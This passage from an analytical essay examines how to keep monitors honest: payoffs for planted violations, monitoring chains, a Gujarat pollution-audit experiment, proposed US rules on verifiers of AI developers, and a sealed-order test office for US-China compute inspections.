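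### What the monitor has to earn

Suppose looking costs a monitor 1 and always reveals whether there is a violation. A tester plants a violation in 5 percent of inspections, and for now nobody commits a real one. The monitor earns R for catching a planted violation and pays F for a false report.

| The monitor | Violation planted (5%) | Nothing planted (95%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports honestly | R − 1 | −1 | 0.05R − 1 |
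| Reports "all clear" without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a violation without looking | R | −F | 0.05R − 0.95F |

Looking beats a blind "all clear" if 0.05R − 1 is above zero, so R has to exceed 20. Looking beats a blind accusation if 0.05R − 1 exceeds 0.05R − 0.95F. R cancels out, so F has to exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The reward has to be large because the monitor looks 20 times, on average, for each violation it finds. A small fine is enough because a blind accusation is wrong 19 times out of 20.

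Unlike the real violations that a bounty depends on, planted ones keep coming however well the monitor does its job.

Rahman's contract uses the same two numbers. A monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and the employer occasionally tells Friday in secret to shirk. If the employer does this 5 percent of the time, Robinson earns 20 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked and 1.05 for correctly reporting that he worked. Friday earns his wage only when the employer told him to work and Robinson confirms that he did, so he has no reason to disobey either instruction.

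Rarer tests require larger rewards. If the tester plants violations in 1 percent of inspections, R has to exceed 100. The average cost stays at about 1 per inspection because the monitor collects the reward less often. But the monitor has to trust the tester to pay a large sum after a long wait. A limit on payments therefore sets a minimum rate of testing. If nobody can pay more than 10, the tester has to plant violations in more than a tenth of inspections.

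Frequent tests can be wasteful when the planted violation does real harm, such as a day of lost work. Rahman suggests a harmless action instead, such as asking Friday to change the colour of his socks. In a data centre, the operator could move a few registered chips to the wrong room. But a monitor who learns to check only the socks will miss real violations, so finding the harmless change must require the same search as finding a real violation.

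Both the reward and the fine have to be larger when detection is imperfect. If a monitor who looks finds only 60 percent of planted violations, the rate in Bova and colleagues' main simulations, the reward R has to exceed 33. The fine then has to be at least 1.75, because a monitor who accuses without looking collects rewards for violations that an honest monitor would miss.

The tester learns of a real violation when the monitor reports one that nobody planted. A monitor might hesitate to report it for fear of the fine, but with R at 21 and F at 1.1, it still gains on average by reporting what it sees unless real violations are about 19 times as common as planted ones. Fining a monitor for a correct report would be unjust, so the tester should investigate before deciding that a report was false.

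### When someone gives away the answer

The tests work only if the monitor doesn't know when one is under way, but the watched party always knows and could reveal it. Suppose a monitor is assigned 100 inspections, each costing 1 unit, and five of them contain planted violations. If the watched party reveals the five dates, the monitor can report all five violations and get a perfect score without looking at anything, saving up to 100 units. The watched party might supply the dates free, because a monitor who has stopped looking will also miss real violations.

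Rahman calls this a notable weakness of the contract. Robinson need not believe what Friday tells him, which partly addresses the weakness. Rahman gives a set of payments under which Friday gains nothing by telling Robinson the truth, but no set of payments to the two of them can stop Robinson from buying the information. Adding a second worker would make a collusion-proof contract possible.

The tester also can't be the monitor or the watched party. If Robinson paid Friday's wages, he would save money by never confirming that Friday had worked. If Friday ran the tests, he would ignore his own secret instructions whenever that saved him from paying Robinson. Two rival states would therefore have trouble running such tests without a third party.

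The obvious remedy for a corrupt monitor is to have a second monitor check the first. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) examines what happens when a third monitor checks the second, and so on. Each monitor can pay to investigate the previous one and then either accuse it or report nothing. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can also take a bribe to hide it.

Honesty in this chain requires ever larger payments:

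1. The reward for exposing a corrupt monitor has to be at least as large as the punishment that monitor faces. Otherwise a bribe leaves both of them better off.
2. A large reward tempts monitors to accuse without investigating. The punishment for doing so has to be larger still, because the next monitor's investigation sometimes fails.
3. The next monitor's reward then has to match that larger punishment.

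If every monitor investigates honestly and finds wrongdoing 90 percent of the time, each reward has to be at least 11 percent larger than the one before. After ten monitors the reward has nearly tripled, and after 50 it is almost 200 times as large. If rewards have a ceiling, some monitor in the chain will have no reason to be honest. The monitor before it then has no reason to be honest either, and the same is true of each earlier monitor, back to the first.

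Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, but this rests on strict assumptions. Monitors care only about money, and any two neighbours in the chain can strike a corrupt deal. In the main version, a monitor who reports nothing also escapes further checks. Without this last assumption, the result holds only if detection is fairly poor, meaning that the chance of exposing a false accuser and the chance of exposing an idle or bribed monitor add up to less than one. The model also leaves out other motives, such as an American inspector's fear of a secret Chinese AI project.

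Planting a violation avoids the chain of monitors checking monitors, because the tester already knows the right answer. But Strulovici points out that Rahman's contract is vulnerable to corruption between the tester and the watched party. A corrupt tester could, for example, excuse a real violation by calling it a test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A tester who can repeat a monitor's measurement doesn't have to plant anything. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat, as they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who measured the plants' air and water pollution and reported to the regulator.

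The auditors had strong reasons to please the plants. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the textile plants that made up most of the sample cost around 40,000 rupees to audit properly. Some auditors apparently skipped some measurements. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

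The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
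- **Repeat measurements.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

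Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants and found large errors in the audits done under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gases, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had also reported that 73 percent were just below the limit, while the engineers found 19 percent in that range.

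Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think the readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to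 distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. The regulator warned of closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. An AI inspectorate would probably change behaviour less if its findings led to no response.

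Because the four parts were tested together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is only weaker evidence about some of them.

| Part of the reform | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Central payment | None; extra income alone can't explain the change, because the same auditors reported differently under the two systems |
| Repeat measurements | Tentative; auditors who had recently been through one reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme |
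| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other group, when this pay began |

The jump coincided exactly with the new payments, which suggests that they contributed to it. But every auditor in the scheme started receiving the accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the scheme depend on one another. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor will choose a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a central pool.

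Duflo and colleagues call repeat measurements a good substitute for planted violations in pollution audits, since pollution varies naturally and an auditor can't guess the reading. A second AI inspector could likewise recount the chips in a data centre. A finished training run is harder to recheck unless the operator kept honest records, so planted violations would be more useful there. Repeat measurements also require the engineers who take them to be honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

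### AI developers and the verifiers they choose

The United States may adopt the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The bill would apply to developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

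The case for outside verification is strong. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are safe to fly and that public companies don't approve their own accounts. OpenAI also supports requiring outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But public companies normally hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market for audits in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly.

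AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers who depend on developers for business have a financial reason to be lenient. It finds the same flaw in several state plans, including California's SB 813 and a pilot that Connecticut enacted this spring. AI Frontiers says SB 813 failed this session, but Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported on 5 September that it had passed.

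The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, and it bars them from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. But a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. For the licensed verifiers, the bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. The department could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like a repeat measurement in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to carry it out.

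Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. This resembles a vigilant incentive, but it would work only if someone discovered what the verifier had missed. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, yet nearly a third of their readings falsely showed compliance. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they faced.

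Other proposals would change who loses money when an assessment is wrong or who funds assessments. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated a danger. This gives insurers a good incentive to assess accident risks carefully when they can cover the losses, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt careful and careless insurers alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body for accreditation and funding, which is closer to the common pool in Gujarat.

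Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI because few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and each needs time to learn how the developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A government could make similarly long assignments for AI and collect fixed fees from the developers.

Paying verifiers for accuracy is a bigger problem. Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instruments, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Planted violations could partly solve this. A regulator could ask a developer to leave a known incident out of the file, or to submit a model with a hidden dangerous skill, and see whether the verifier noticed. However, the developer would know about the test and would have a strong incentive to warn a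 verifier it had chosen and wanted to keep. Planted violations would therefore work much better once the government chose the verifier.

### How two states might test each other's inspectors

A similar test could work between the United States and China, although they have no government above them to run it. As an illustration, suppose the two countries have agreed to cap training compute, and each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. China has no interest in making American inspectors more diligent, so it shouldn't design their tests. The two governments could instead fund a small neutral test office.

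1. The office decides by lot how many tests each country will host that year, and when and where. It keeps the number secret.
2. Before a test, it sends a sealed order to a few officials in the host country. The order gives the site, the chips' serial numbers, the dates and the exact size of the violation.
3. The office gives both governments a hash of the order, so that they can check later that nobody has altered it. A long random number in the order prevents anyone from guessing its contents. The office sends a hash every week, usually of a blank order, so that a new hash doesn't signal a test.
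4. The officials arrange the violation. They might run an undeclared training job on 100 chips for a week.
5. Inspectors who find something tell the office first. It has 48 hours to produce a matching order, and if it can't, both governments treat the finding as a suspected violation.
6. At the end of the year, the office opens every order, including those for tests that the inspectors missed.

Even a few tests would be informative. In the two-state game, monitoring without false alarms deters cheating once it catches more than one violation in three. Inspectors who caught exactly one in three would have a 1 in 27 chance of catching all of three planted violations. A perfect score on three tests would therefore be fairly strong evidence that their detection rate was above one in three, provided the tests resembled real cheating and nobody had warned the inspectors.

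The sealed order is meant to stop a government caught training a forbidden model from claiming that it was testing the inspectors. Letting the host write its own orders would be nearly as bad as having none, because it could file one for every real violation and open it only if inspectors found the violation.

A host could also use a genuine order as cover for something larger, so each test must be too small to be useful to the host. Under the assumptions of the earlier compute calculation, 100 chips running for a week perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the illustrative cap of 10^25. Anything beyond the chips and dates specified in the order would count as a real violation.

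A corrupt official in the test office might also sell a government a test order to cover for a violation it was planning. Requiring both an American and a Chinese official to sign each order would make such a sale harder, but one of the two would come from the inspectors' own country and could warn them about the test. The governments would have to decide which risk worried them more.

A planted violation could also cause a crisis. An American spy might hear about the undeclared training job and report it to Washington, where nobody would know that it was a test. If the United States was prepared to sabotage Chinese AI projects, 48 hours might be too long to wait. Leaders would need a way to get an answer from the office within an hour or two, and they would have to believe it. After several tests, they might also assume that a real violation was just another test.

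The host would also learn from the tests what inspectors overlook. If inspectors never ask about the 100 chips, the host has found a method it could later use on a larger scale. The office could keep the scores secret until the end of the year and vary the methods, but the host would still know whether anyone had come to ask questions. UN inspectors in Iraq faced a similar difficulty, because governments that gave them tips could learn from how they responded.

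Small planted violations would be most useful for testing how well inspectors do routine work, such as counting chips and comparing logs with the computing actually done. They would be a much weaker test of whether inspectors could find a secret project on which a government had spent billions of dollars, because nobody is going to build a hidden data centre just for a test.
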